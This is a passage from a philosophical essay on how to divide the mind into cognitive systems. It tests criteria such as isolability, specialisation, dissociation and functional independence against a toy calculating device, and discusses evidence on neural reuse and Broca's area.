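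That raises the *abstraction problem*, which is how much detail to include when deciding whether two mechanisms are the same. For example, expectations help people see things in noisy images. Expectations might do this by suppressing the signals that match them, so that only the errors need further processing, or by strengthening those signals. These are one mechanism if we describe them as "using predictions to improve perception" and two if we describe what happens to the signals. No two brains are identical in every detail, so some differences have to be irrelevant. Francken and colleagues argue that we can only tell which ones by considering the capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain.

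The *boundary problem* is how to distinguish the parts of a mechanism from its surroundings and background conditions. An electromagnet attracts nothing without a power source, but it isn't obvious that the power source is part of the magnet. Room temperature also affects the strength of the magnet's pull. Neuroscientists usually address this problem by comparing damaged brains with healthy ones, or activity during a task with activity during rest. These comparisons show which parts are relevant to the chosen task, so researchers must already have decided that the task measures the capacity they want to explain.

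Francken and colleagues think the circle need not be vicious, because researchers can return with a better question or a different task from the one they started with. For example, two studies of expectation had supported different mechanisms. A third used sounds to create expectations about striped patterns, and its results favoured, at least for now, the mechanism that strengthens expected signals. Similarly, people first judged heat by how things felt and used those judgements to develop thermometers, which could later correct the judgements.

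This defence convincingly explains how research can make progress, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same result. Francken and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may settle on a list of capacities that fits together well but is worse than one nobody has considered.

### Do the boundaries depend on the question?

Francken and colleagues conclude that there can be several legitimate ways to divide the mind, depending on what researchers want to explain, predict or control. They hold that every legitimate division has to respect the facts about what causes what, but that those facts don't single out one division. A researcher who wants to compare behaviour may reasonably group the two ways of using expectations together, while one who wants to know how the signals change may separate them.

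The device's power supply, P, seems to support this view. A technician who wants to know why the device has stopped multiplying would be right to include P, since a loss of power is an obvious explanation. Someone who wants to know how the device gets from 3 and 4 to 12 would be right to leave it out.

A realist can reply that the technician and the other person are asking different questions. The technician wants to know why the device returns nothing rather than 12, and the other person wants to know why it returns 12 rather than 16. Changing P affects whether the device returns 12 or nothing but, in normal conditions, not whether it returns 12 or 16. Our interests influence which question we ask, but once we state it fully, the facts determine whether P is relevant. This reply seems right for the device, although it implies that "the mechanism for multiplication" is an incomplete description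 until someone specifies the alternative to 12.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) defend realism about computation more generally against critics who argue that what a system computes depends on how somebody interprets it. For example, the same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or for stock-market prices. Ma and Kanai reply that these critics treat three separate choices as one.

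The *labels* researchers choose for a system's states are arbitrary, because renaming the states does not change any prediction about what the system will do. Researchers also choose a *partition* by deciding where the system ends, how to divide up its possible states, and which interventions to consider. Theory guides this choice, but experiments can show that it was a bad one, for instance if changing one variable doesn't have the effects the partition led researchers to expect. The last choice is the *grain*, the level of detail at which to describe the system. Ma and Kanai argue that once researchers have settled on a partition and a criterion, the system's behavior determines the right grain.

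One such criterion is *effective information*, which measures how much we learn about a system's next state by knowing which state an experimenter has put it in. Suppose that a part has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves at random to one of those same three states, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If an experimenter puts the part in each state equally often, the four next states are also equally common, so there are 2 bits of uncertainty about the next state. Knowing the initial state leaves log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, in three cases out of four and none in the other. The average is 1.19 bits, so we learn about 0.81 bits. If we treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, the part has two states and always stays in the one it is put in. Setting these two equally often gives 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the initial state removes all of it. The coarser description is therefore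 more informative, regardless of how we label the states.

Ma and Kanai developed these distinctions for a debate about consciousness. Some critics hold that computation can't make a system conscious because it exists only relative to an interpreter. Ma and Kanai answer that this objection defeats theories that rely on labels, but not those that rely on a system's own causal organisation. They hold that a computational property must be independent of labels to be relevant to consciousness. They do not claim that this independence is sufficient, or that any particular system is conscious.

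Different criteria can select different grains, as Ma and Kanai acknowledge, so researchers still have to choose a criterion. In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes explicitly bases that choice on an explanatory aim. Experiments on one adder will reveal wiring details that other adders lack, so they don't show which details matter to the adding. Fuentes proposes describing computing mechanisms in terms of components that many systems share, such as logic gates, so that a few components can explain as many cases as possible. A pragmatist could readily accept this, since it makes the right level of detail depend partly on what we want from an explanation.

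Of the three choices, the partition matters most for deciding which parts belong to a system, and it is the one about which Ma and Kanai claim the least. They say that experiments can count against a partition, not that the system itself determines one. In the device, experiments count against including T in the mechanism for multiplication, because changing T never changes a product, regardless of anyone's interests. But experiments don't decide between a partition that includes P and one that treats it as a background condition, because both predict that the device will stop multiplying when the current fails.

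## How the criteria deal with gerrymandered and disjunctive components

The device with an adder A, a loop L, a thermometer T and a power supply P has fifteen possible collections of components, and each collection is a candidate mechanism for each of the device's three tasks. The right answers are A for adding, A with L for multiplying, and T for reading the temperature. A good criterion should exclude the other fourteen collections for each task, along with any component that someone invents to suit a made-up task.

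Isolability can't rule out gerrymandered components by itself. Suppose someone proposes that A, L and T together do the multiplying. To test this, we imagine that nothing outside the collection computes anything. The only part outside it is P, which computes nothing anyway, so the imagined situation is the same as the actual one. L calls A four times, and the collection returns 12 for 3 × 4. The collection passes even though T contributes nothing, because the definition doesn't require every part of a substrate to contribute.

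Adding parts to an isolable substrate can never make it fail, because the parts that performed the task are still there. For multiplication, all four collections that contain both A and L pass. For addition, all eight that contain A pass, and for temperature, all eight that contain T. If a mind had 20 parts and two of them performed a task together, 2¹⁸ (262,144) collections would be isolable with respect to that task. Isolability can rule out a substrate for being too small, since L can't multiply without A, but not for being too large.

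### Excluding surplus parts

Specialisation excludes many substrates that are too large, because Lyons requires the task to be an "exhaustive specification" of what the substrate computes. "Multiplies two numbers" is not exhaustive for A, L and T together, because it leaves out the temperature readings. The whole device fails specialisation for the same reason, whichever of its three tasks we choose.

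Taken literally, this would also exclude A with L, so the verdicts here are based on the more generous reading, which counts only the additions L requires. That leaves two collections for each task, one with the power supply and one without it.

P passes because it computes nothing, so leaving it out can't make a description of the task incomplete. A burnt-out thermometer or a patch of dead tissue beside a face recogniser would pass for the same reason. Treating the system as a virtual machine excludes all of these, but only if we already know which operations are part of multiplying.

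A simpler remedy is to require a substrate to be *minimal*, meaning that no smaller substrate inside it is isolable with respect to the same task. A, L and P together fail this test because A and L are enough, and A, L and T fail for the same reason. A and L together pass, whatever else A does for users. Minimality is not one of the three conditions, but it excludes any surplus part. It works less well for parts that back each other up, such as matching areas in the two halves of the brain, because the system may still perform the task without one of them.

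### Adding or reading the temperature

None of this excludes the pair of A and T, proposed as a component that "adds or reads temperature". The function *h*, which gives a sum for a pair of numbers and a reading for a voltage, covers everything that A and T compute, so the pair specialises in it. The pair is isolable, since both parts work while L is idle. It is also minimal, because it would give no sums without A and no readings without T. Any collection specialises in the task that completely describes what it computes, so a theorist who may invent tasks freely can always satisfy the specialisation condition.

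The remaining criterion is unitariness, and why the pair fails it depends on what has to cohere. If the parts have to cohere, as in the earlier reconstruction, the pair fails because A handles the numbers without T, and T handles the voltages without A.

We can join the device's three tasks with "or" in four ways. "Adds or reads temperature", "multiplies or reads temperature" and all three together fail, because T always works alone. "Adds or multiplies" passes, because L can't multiply without A. This seems right, since an engineer would probably be happy to call A and L an arithmetic unit.

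Lyons's 2010 definition suggests that the task has to be cohesive instead. If so, A with T fails because adding has nothing to do with reading the temperature. But this version requires a way to recognise cohesive tasks, and looking for the word "or" in a task's description is not enough.

Whether a word seems disjunctive depends on the language we start with, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and used "bleen" for things that are blue if examined before that date and green otherwise. "Grue" looks disjunctive to us and "green" looks simple, but people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise".

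We can do the same with tasks. Let *sumdiff* be the function that adds two numbers if the first is below 100 and otherwise subtracts the second from the first. Let *diffsum* be the function that subtracts the second number from the first if the first is below 100 and otherwise adds them.

| Input | Sumdiff | Diffsum | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | −1 | 7 |
| 150 and 4 | 146 | 154 | 154 |

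In a language with words only for sumdiff and diffsum, addition is the disjunctive task, because it matches sumdiff below 100 and diffsum at 100 and above.

Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have long used to make predictions. By that standard, a task would be cohesive if psychologists had often used it in their explanations. This would exclude "adds or reads temperature", but it would also have favoured the old faculties of memory and judgement over Gall's proposals simply because they were older.

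David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that some properties are *natural* regardless of anyone's language. Things that share a natural property really do resemble each other, and natural properties help explain what things can do. The clearest examples are fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge. Other properties are more or less natural depending on how complicated it is to define them in fundamental terms, so green is more natural than grue. This ranking helps with emeralds but gives poor results for mental tasks, because a definition of face recognition in terms of mass and charge would be enormously long, probably much longer than a definition of "adds or reads temperature".

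Someone could instead look for tasks that are natural in psychology, meaning ones that appear in good psychological explanations. But this risks making the account circular. Psychologists treat recognising faces as one task partly because they think one system does it. If a collection is a system only when its task is natural, and a task is natural only when a system performs it, we can't use either idea to reject A with T. Revising the lists of tasks and systems together, as Francken and colleagues recommend, might not settle this, since two different pairs of lists could each be consistent.

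The ban would also exclude some real systems, such as those that map faces to identities. This mapping is extremely disjunctive because no rule explains why one face is Anna's and another is Ben's. A complete description of it would be a long list joined by "or".

Requiring the parts to cohere avoids both problems. Whether A needs T is a causal question with the same answer in every language. Describing A as computing "sumdiff below 100 and diffsum from there on" does not divide it, because A has no separate part that handles numbers below 100.

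This version needs some restriction on what counts as a part. Otherwise we could divide A into "A in the morning" and "A in the afternoon", each of which does its share of the additions unaided, and even A would fail. Lewis's idea is more useful here, because a chip that lasts all day is a more natural object than its morning half. Engineers and biologists can identify lasting parts without first deciding which mental tasks are natural, so relying on their judgement doesn't reintroduce the circularity.

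### Separate systems joined by a shared part

The reconstruction doesn't allow the pieces to share parts, which prevents a calculator's stored multiplication table from being divided into its rows. But the rule also allows some arbitrary components. Suppose A and T both send their results to a converter, D, which turns signals into digits on a screen. Someone proposes A, T and D as a component that "displays sums or temperatures". If we divide it, only one piece can keep D, and the other displays nothing. The component therefore counts as unitary, though it is almost as arbitrary as A with T.

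Allowing the pieces to share parts would exclude this component, but it would also break up the table, because both have one shared part and several private parts that never interact. The shared part is D in the component and the mechanism that finds the right row in the table.

The two cases differ in how much of the computing the common part does. In the table, the common part compares the input with each row in turn until it finds a match, and the matching row only supplies a stored number. D does only a small last step, after A or T has done nearly everything. We could therefore treat unitariness as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the computing the pieces share. The table would then be highly unitary, while A, T and D together would be barely unitary.

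This is probably the best repair, though it gives no sharp cut-off, and we often don't know how much of the work two systems in a real brain share. The double dissociation between faces and objects, for example, doesn't show how much of either system consists of early vision, so we can't tell from it whether "recognises faces or objects" is the task of a third system or just a way of talking about two.

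### The other criteria on the same cases

The device didn't evolve, so we have to use its designer's intentions in place of evolved purpose. The table shows whether each proposal would count as a system under each criterion. The last row is included to check that a criterion doesn't rule out every proposal, which would make it useless.

| Proposal | Lyons | Dissociation | Encapsulation | Purpose | Mutual manipulability |
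|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with T, for "adds or reads temperature" | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, L and T, for multiplication | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| L alone, for multiplication | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The whole device, for each task | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A with L, for multiplication (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps with P |

Under the dissociation criterion, A and T are two systems, because damage to A stops the adding and spares the thermometer, and damage to T does the reverse. The criterion also excludes T from the system for multiplication, which continues when T breaks. But L alone passes, because damage to L removes multiplication and nothing else. A with L also passes when we compare it with T, so the criterion doesn't distinguish the right answer, A with L, from the fragment, L alone.

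Excluding A with T depends on somebody comparing adding with reading the temperature. If a researcher treated recognising faces and moving a foot as one ability and compared it only with hearing, a double dissociation could make the pair look like a single component. This is unlikely with faces and feet, but it could happen with two abilities that researchers always test together. If researchers instead divided a component wherever an injury could divide it, they would bring back Shallice's problem of the blind spots. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, used a simple electrical system as a case study to argue that double dissociations can mislead even when a system is modular.

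**Encapsulation.** Joining two encapsulated components always produces another encapsulated component, because if neither can use information from outside itself, the pair can't use information from outside the pair. A with T therefore passes. The whole device also passes, at least with respect to information held in other components, because there are no components outside it. Fodor could exclude A with T by requiring a module to have a narrow subject matter, but he would then have to say which subjects belong together.

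L fails because it draws on A while working. Fragments at the end of a series of stages, such as a late stage of vision, can still pass. Fodor used encapsulation to distinguish modules from other parts rather than to find the parts, so this is not really an objection to him.

**Purpose.** A and T each have a purpose that explains why they are in the device, so a purpose for the pair would explain nothing more. L is more awkward because the designer included it so that the device could multiply, which makes multiplication its purpose even though it can't multiply alone. Similarly, on Barrett and Kurzban's definition, tissue that evolved for recognising faces could be the face module even if it didn't include the early vision it depends on. An evolutionary psychologist can avoid this by also requiring a mechanism to be able to solve its problem, but that comes close to requiring isolability.

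The correct verdict on A with L also assumes that the designer meant A to serve L. If A came from an older machine that only added, its original purpose would have been adding, and L would be the only part made for multiplication.

**Mutual manipulability.** This test requires choosing a phenomenon first. If the phenomenon is "adding or reading the temperature", changing A changes some of the results, and a request for a sum activates A. The same is true of T and requests for a temperature, so both count as components. The new mechanists would reasonably reply that nobody should treat this as one phenomenon, but they have to decide that before applying the test. For multiplication, the test correctly excludes T. It also rejects L as the whole mechanism, because A passes as well. The power supply passes too, unless we require its influence on the answer to be specific.

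Only Lyons's conditions give the right verdict in every row, partly because the comparison uses the more generous reading of specialisation and a reconstruction of unitariness that he may not have intended. Lyons also wrote his conditions to answer this question, whereas most of the other criteria were developed for other purposes.

### Copies of the same detector

The device has only one part of each kind, but a brain may have many copies of a circuit that perform the same operation. People notice the repeated syllable in "dubaba" and can also notice repetition in what they see. Endress (2019), in *Duplications and domain-generality*, calls a mechanism that detects repetition an "identity-detector" and argues that people have several.

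Humans, ducklings and bees can all detect repetition, and the ability extends to vision and smell, so it can't be specific to human language. Yet even within language, people detect repetition in some classes of items and not in others. Endress thinks this would be surprising if a single detector worked across all domains. He suggests that evolution copied the detector, so that language, vision and smell each have their own, and perhaps more than one. He calls such mechanisms "domain-bound" because each copy works in only one domain, even though several domains use the same operation.

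Evolution copies useful structures. Old World monkeys and apes gained a third type of colour receptor when the gene for a light-sensitive protein duplicated. In birds that learn their songs, the brain regions for song learning may be copies of older regions that control movement. These examples make it plausible that evolution could copy a mental mechanism, but they are not evidence that it copied this one.

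Comparing people's performance across domains would give more direct evidence. Endress holds that a person can use a domain-bound operation in several domains at the same time, and that their skill with it in one domain poorly predicts their skill in another. Poor correlations are weaker evidence for separate copies than they may seem. Suppose that one detector serves both syllables and shapes, and that differences in the detector account for 20 per cent of the variation in people's scores on each task. The rest comes from unrelated differences, such as those in hearing and eyesight. The correlation between the two scores would be √0.2 × √0.2, or 0.2, even though everyone uses a single detector. Simultaneous use is harder to explain with a single detector, unless it can switch quickly between tasks.

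If there are separate copies, we could call them one mechanism, several mechanisms of the same kind, or a disjunctive component like A with T. The two versions of unitariness classify them differently. "Detects repetition" is as cohesive as most tasks that psychologists study, so all the copies could form one system under the version that requires a cohesive task. But if the syllable detector and the shape detector can each work without the other, they are two systems under the version that requires cohesive parts.

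The second answer is better, because an injury could destroy one detector and leave the other working. It also shows that a ban on unnatural tasks would be too weak, since a scattered collection of parts may have a natural task. Still, the copies have more in common than A and T do, because they perform the same operation on different inputs. A discovery about how one works may well apply to the others. The most accurate description is therefore "several mechanisms of one kind."

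People often disagree about such cases because they use "mechanism" both for an operation and for the components that carry it out. Endress gives the example of judging how the parts of an object are arranged, which people may do for both faces and xylophones. If one brain area does this for faces and another for xylophones, the operation is general but each area is specialised, so whether "the mechanism" is general depends on which of the two is meant.

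Endress also draws the boundaries of a domain differently from Lyons. He excludes early vision from the domain of face recognition because it works just as well for xylophones. What remains without early vision would be only a fragment by the isolability condition. Endress's boundary can be useful for showing what is special about processing faces, and Lyons's for showing what it takes to recognise one.

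Copies are also a problem for Krickel's requirement that a cognitive component take part however experimenters test a capacity. The syllable detector is inactive when they test people with shapes, as is the shape detector when they use syllables. Neither would therefore be a cognitive component of detecting repetition in general, although one of them detects the repetition in each test. Krickel could reply that "detecting repetition" names several capacities, but she would need to know about the separate detectors first.

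Copies sometimes belong to one system. In Old World monkeys, each colour receptor uses only one of the two proteins that resulted from the duplication. A single type of receptor can't distinguish a change in colour from a change in brightness, so the brain must compare the signals from different types. The receptors and the circuits that compare their signals are therefore parts of one system for seeing colour.

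## Parts that serve many tasks

Several copies of one operation can serve different tasks, as the repetition detectors may do. A single part can also contribute to several tasks. In the device, the adder A works both when a user wants a sum and when the loop L multiplies. If most parts of a brain are like A, no region is devoted to one task, which is a problem for the idea that cognitive systems are specialised.

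How serious the problem is depends on how we read Lyons's specialisation condition. On the literal reading, a substrate with even one reused part will probably fail the condition. The more generous reading counts only the operations that belong to the task, so it allows any amount of reuse. But on that reading, researchers can't find a system just by looking for tissue that is active during one task and idle during all others.

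### Anderson's evidence for neural reuse

Neural reuse is the use of one neural circuit for several different cognitive tasks. The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued in *Neural reuse* (2010) that such reuse is normal in the brain, because evolution can often produce a new ability with fewer resources by combining existing circuits than by growing new ones. If he is right, a typical region should contribute to very different kinds of task. Regions that evolved early should have more uses than recent ones, since they have been available for longer. Abilities that evolved late, such as language, should depend on widely scattered regions, because there is little reason for the useful circuits to be next to each other.

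Anderson tested the first prediction on 1,469 brain-scanning experiments from a database. They covered eleven domains, including vision, emotion, language, mathematics and memory, and together reported 10,701 activations. Each experiment compared brain activity during a task with activity during a control task. For example, people might read words in one condition and look at meaningless symbols in the other. Subtracting the second pattern of activity from the first removes the activity caused by just seeing marks on a screen.

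He then divided the cortex into 998 small regions and counted the domains in which each was active. Of the 968 active regions, 889 (about 92 per cent) were active in at least two domains, and the average was 4.32 domains. When he used 66 large regions instead, the average rose to 9.09. Reuse was more common in regions involved in perception or action, but of the 196 small regions active in neither, 143 were active in two or more domains.

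The difference between 4.32 and 9.09 shows how much the result depends on region size. A large enough region would be active in all eleven domains even if every circuit inside it had only one use. Counting domains is also sensitive to errors, because a single misplaced activation can make a region look reused. The small regions averaged about eleven activations each. Suppose a region with eleven activations serves only one domain, and each activation has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a neighbouring region with a different use. The chance of at least one error is then about 69 per cent (1 − 0.9¹¹), so most single-use regions would appear to have more than one use. But these regions would average only 1.1 errors each, and therefore at most 2.1 domains. About three activations in ten would have to be misplaced to produce an average of 4.32.

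A later measure is less sensitive to stray activations. *Neural Reuse in the Evolution and Development of the Brain* (Anderson and Penner-Wilger, 2012) describes a diversity score that is 0 if a region is active in only one domain and 1 if it is equally active in all eleven domains. The average score was 0.70 for 78 large regions and 0.52 for 595 small ones. However, a region that contains two kinds of tissue would still get a high score.

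Anderson and Penner-Wilger also asked whether different domains use the same regions in the same combinations. They counted two regions as connected in a domain if both were active in the same task more often than their separate rates of activity would predict. They measured the overlap between the networks for each pair of domains with Dice's coefficient, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the two networks' sizes. For example, two networks of ten regions each that share six regions score 2 × 6 / 20, or 0.6.

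| | Brain networks | Random networks of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of regions | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of connections | 0.09 | 0.14 |

If each domain had its own regions, both kinds of overlap should be low, and if the whole brain worked on everything in the same way, both should be high. Anderson and Penner-Wilger argue that the observed pattern favours reuse, in which the same regions work together in different combinations. This arrangement would be very flexible, since even six regions have 15 possible pairwise connections and therefore 2¹⁵ (32,768) possible patterns of connection.

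Random networks already score 0.50, because two random halves of any set share about half of their members. Most of the 0.60 overlap therefore probably reflects only how many regions each domain involves. The result for connections is more informative, because the domains share fewer connections than chance would predict.

The evidence for Anderson's other predictions is weaker. He used a region's distance from the back of the brain as a rough guide to how recently it evolved, and found a correlation of −0.31 between a region's position and the number of domains in which it was active. The correlation is in the direction he predicted, but position accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation (0.31²). He also found that language tasks involved more widely scattered regions than tasks in any other domain he tested, as he had predicted for an ability that evolved late.

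Brain stimulation also provides evidence for reuse. In a study by Roux and colleagues that Anderson describes, electrical stimulation of one site in the left angular gyrus, a region towards the back of the brain, disrupted both arithmetic and people's awareness of their fingers. Magnetic pulses over the same region disrupted finger awareness and comparisons between numbers. This is better evidence than overlapping activity in brain scans, because it suggests that both tasks need something at that site. But the stimulation might have affected two neighbouring circuits, so it doesn't prove that the tasks share one.

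### Language and general-purpose zones in Broca's area

Broca's area seems to be a clear example of reuse, since it has roles in speech, music, handling objects and ordering actions. Anderson adds preparing movements, recognising and imitating other people's actions, and imagining a person moving. *Broca's area network in language function* lists more uses for area 44, the rear part of Broca's area, including arithmetic and imagining being touched.

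Several researchers have proposed that Broca's area performs a single operation that explains these uses. Fiebach and Schubotz suggested in 2006 that the area puts many kinds of item in sequence. In the same year, Tettamanti and Weniger suggested that it processes hierarchies, in which smaller units form parts of larger ones. In "the dog that chased the cat ran away", for example, "ran away" goes with "the dog", although "the cat" is closer. Actions have a similar structure, since filling a kettle is part of boiling water, which is part of making tea.

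Broca's area seems to contain at least two parts, though these proposals treat it as one. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, scanned 40 people while they read sentences and lists of invented words. In nearly everyone, one zone responded more to the sentences and another more to the invented words, which were harder to remember. The results for six other tasks, each with an easy and a hard version, came from 10 to 16 people per task. The table gives some of the results for areas 44 and 45, which make up Broca's area, as percentage changes in the scanner's signal.

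| | Language zone, area 45 | Language zone, area 44 | General zone, area 45 | General zone, area 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences minus invented words | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.38 | −0.35 |
| Hard minus easy addition | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| More minus fewer locations to remember | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| More minus fewer digits to remember | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Hard minus easy Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

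In the Stroop task, people have to ignore a habitual response, typically by naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The general-purpose zones responded more to the hard version of nearly every task, although the difference for digits in area 45 was not statistically significant. The language zone in area 45 did not respond more to the hard version of any task. The language zone in area 44 did so for digits and the Stroop task, and these differences were almost as large as the difference between its responses to sentences and to invented words. It may be less specialised than its name suggests, though both tasks may involve words.

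The language zone is surrounded by general-purpose tissue, and its position varies slightly from person to person. This affects how we should interpret Anderson's database, which assigns activations to regions with fixed boundaries. Suppose a spot contains language tissue in 60 per cent of people and general-purpose tissue in the rest. If the language tissue responds only to sentences and the general-purpose tissue only to arithmetic, each with a strength of 1, the average responses at that spot will be 0.6 to sentences and 0.4 to arithmetic. The spot will look reused even though it responds to only one of the tasks in each person. *The Extended Language Network*, a study of 772 people, gives a similar explanation for why areas defined by fixed positions appear less selective for language than areas located separately in each person.

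Subtracting a control task doesn't fully solve this problem, because the control is often easier than the main task. A general-purpose region that responds to difficulty would then appear in experiments on language, mathematics and memory. Campbell and Tyler (2018) argue in *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain* that activity outside the language areas often comes from the tasks researchers use to study language. When people listened with no task to perform, processing syntax involved only the auditory areas and a network in the left frontal and temporal lobes.

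Other studies support the division between language and general-purpose areas. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, 52 people read sentences and invented words under six sets of instructions. Each person's language areas were in the same places under all six, while the general-purpose areas responded to both kinds of material whenever people had a task to do. According to *The language network is not engaged in object categorization*, the language areas are not involved in categorizing objects. In *Domain-general and language-specific contributions to speech production in a second language*, general-purpose areas in the network that controls bilingual speech did not respond significantly more to clear speech than to degraded speech.

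Some methods separate the two kinds of tissue less clearly. *Domain‐general and domain‐specific functional networks of Broca's area underlying language processing* (Bulut, 2023) pooled earlier studies and found that each of three subdivisions of Broca's area belonged to both a language network and a general-purpose one. But pooling is likely to blur zones whose positions vary from person to person, so the finding doesn't show that the same tissue belongs to both networks.

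It now seems unlikely that a single operation explains everything Broca's area does, though one could still explain what a single zone within it does. Fedorenko and colleagues did not test music or actions, and their tasks varied in difficulty rather than in whether people had to process a sequence or a hierarchy. Their results are evidence against reuse in the language zone but not in the general-purpose zones, which contribute to many different tasks. Reuse therefore seems common, but Anderson's figures probably exaggerate it, and some tissue is much more selective than they suggest.

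### Workings and uses

Bergeron argues that a part with many uses can still be specialised, because the word "function" has two senses. A *working* is a low-level operation that a part performs, and a *use* is a cognitive task that the operation contributes to. In the device, adding two numbers is A's working, and its uses include giving a user a sum and helping to multiply. Bergeron drew a similar distinction earlier in his dissertation, *Cognitive architecture and the brain*.

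Anderson uses research on monkeys to show how a working might acquire a new use. When Michael Graziano and his colleagues stimulated one site in the mouth area of the monkeys' motor cortex, the jaw and tongue moved to a particular position, wherever they started from. The researchers suggest that this helps monkeys eat, and that a similar mechanism could have been a precursor of human speech sounds, each of which requires a particular mouth position. The working would be moving the mouth to a set position, and it would have been used first for eating and later for speaking as well.

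Anderson also thinks that a circuit's workings stay fairly fixed while its uses change. If any circuit could easily take on any job, he argues, evolution should have built each ability from neighbouring circuits, because long connections take more resources to maintain. The circuits used for language are widely scattered, which suggests to him that particular circuits had abilities their neighbours lacked. This argument is reasonable, but if Campbell and Tyler are right, some of the scatter may come from the tasks used to study language rather than from language itself.

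Bergeron next defines when two parts have separate workings. A system S is *functionally independent* of another system O with respect to a working W if S performs W and could still perform it if no part of O performed any working. If O is also independent of S with respect to its own working, the two are functionally independent systems. "Could" again assumes that S receives the information it needs. Bergeron modelled this definition on Lyons's isolability condition. Unlike that condition, it requires only one other system to stop computing, and it is not meant to settle what counts as a cognitive system.

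Bergeron says that functionally independent systems cannot share parts. Suppose the systems for recognising faces and objects share an early stage of vision, as they seem to. If every part of the object system stopped working, the shared stage would stop too, and the face system could no longer do its job. So the two systems are not functionally independent, even though brain damage can dissociate them. Bergeron wants this result because he is looking for components that each have their own working, and a shared stage would belong to two components.

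His definition doesn't quite guarantee it, because the shared part may be irrelevant to the working in question. In the device, we could propose A and the thermometer T as one system, and L and T as another. If L and T stop, A can still add, and if A and T stop, L can still keep its running total, provided it receives sums from somewhere. The two systems are therefore functionally independent of each other, although both contain T. Bergeron could exclude such cases by requiring every part of a system to contribute to its working, much like the minimality requirement that helped Lyons's account exclude surplus parts.

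### Parts that work together when reading aloud

The dual-route model of reading aloud shows why Bergeron wants a relation other than dissociability. Despite its name, the model has three routes from print to speech, because a reader can look up whole words with or without going through their meanings. Both look-up routes include the letter units and the store of spellings, and in these routes damage to the store also impairs the letter units.

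Suppose a smudge covers part of the last letter of "work", so it could be a "k" or an "r". The units for both letters become partly active. The store contains "work" but not "worr", so the entry for "work" becomes active and sends back signals that strengthen the "k" unit and suppress the "r" unit. If the store is damaged, the letter units no longer receive those signals and may fail to identify the letter.

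The letter units are still functionally independent of the store in their working, which is to combine the signals they receive and strengthen the best-supported letter. If an experimenter recorded the store's signals, destroyed the store, and then played the signals back, the letter units would still choose "k". Similarly, the store could find the entry for "work" if it received the right pattern of letter activity from another source. Bergeron therefore counts them as two components, although they are not dissociable in normal reading.

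The same test clearly shows that A and L are functionally independent. With A turned off, L can still request sums, store the totals and count the calls if a tape supplies the sums. This is enough for functional independence because those operations are all that L does, though it was not enough to make L isolable with respect to multiplication. A can also add with L turned off. T is functionally independent of both.

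Bergeron and Lyons therefore divide the device differently. Lyons's conditions, on the generous reading, identify A as the system for addition and A with L as the system for multiplication. These systems are not functionally independent, because A with L cannot multiply if A stops. Bergeron's relation identifies A and L as separate components, each with its own operation. The two answers don't conflict, because Lyons wants to know which parts perform a whole task and Bergeron wants to know which reusable parts the task depends on. But Bergeron's account can't replace Lyons's, because knowing that A and L are independent doesn't tell us that multiplication requires both.

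It is also harder to test than dissociability. Researchers can supply missing signals to a computer model, but rarely to a brain. If a patient's letter recognition gets worse after losing the store, the letter units may be intact but lack information, or they may be damaged too. The patient's performance could be the same in both cases.

### Whether modules can share parts

Carruthers accepted reuse before Anderson's 2010 article, and he thinks it is compatible with a mind made mostly of modules, in his weak sense of components that can dissociate. He argues that evolution should produce many modules, because changing one ability is safer if it doesn't disrupt the others, but that modules should share parts wherever this saves energy without making processing much less efficient. Ritchie and Carruthers (2010) defend the compatibility of modules with most forms of reuse in *Massive modularity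 is consistent with most forms of neural reuse*, their commentary on Anderson's article.

Anderson objects that if two functions need systems that can be changed separately, those systems cannot share parts. Carruthers had compared modules to hi-fi components, which can share a pair of speakers. Anderson thinks the brain may be more like a boom-box, in which the radio and tape player share many small components, so changing a chip to improve the radio might also change the tape player. His evidence includes a study in which children understood what they read better when they handled objects that represented the story.

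His objection is logically too strong, because two systems that share some parts can still be modified separately if each also has a part of its own. Slowing L affects multiplication but not addition, although both tasks use A. The important question is therefore how much the brain's systems share. If two networks of equal size had an overlap of 0.6, 40 per cent of each network's regions would be outside the other, which is enough for damage to separate them. But only 79 of Anderson's 968 small regions were active in a single domain. It is therefore hard to find parts that separate language from everything else, though it may be fairly easy to find parts that separate it from attention.

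In the extreme case, two systems might use exactly the same regions and differ only in the connections between them. An injury that cut the right connections could still impair one system without the other, so they might count as modules in Carruthers's weak sense. But such a module would be a pattern of cooperation between regions rather than a piece of tissue, and it would have little in common with the hi-fi components Carruthers used to explain modules. Stanley and De Brigard (2016) point out that network scientists already have algorithms for finding specialised groups of cooperating regions, and that these algorithms are compatible with Anderson's view.

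Anderson also answers two arguments that a brain with so much sharing could not have evolved. Carruthers argues, following Herbert Simon, that complex things have to develop from stable sub-units, just as a watchmaker who is often interrupted does better to finish small assemblies first. Anderson replies that new abilities can emerge gradually from old parts as well as from new ones. The other argument is that tasks that share circuits would constantly interfere with one another. Anderson replies that animals rarely face all their problems at once, and that interference does appear when people have to do too much at the same time, such as when operating complicated machinery. These replies show only that a brain with heavy sharing could have evolved.

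### When "sequencing" describes almost anything

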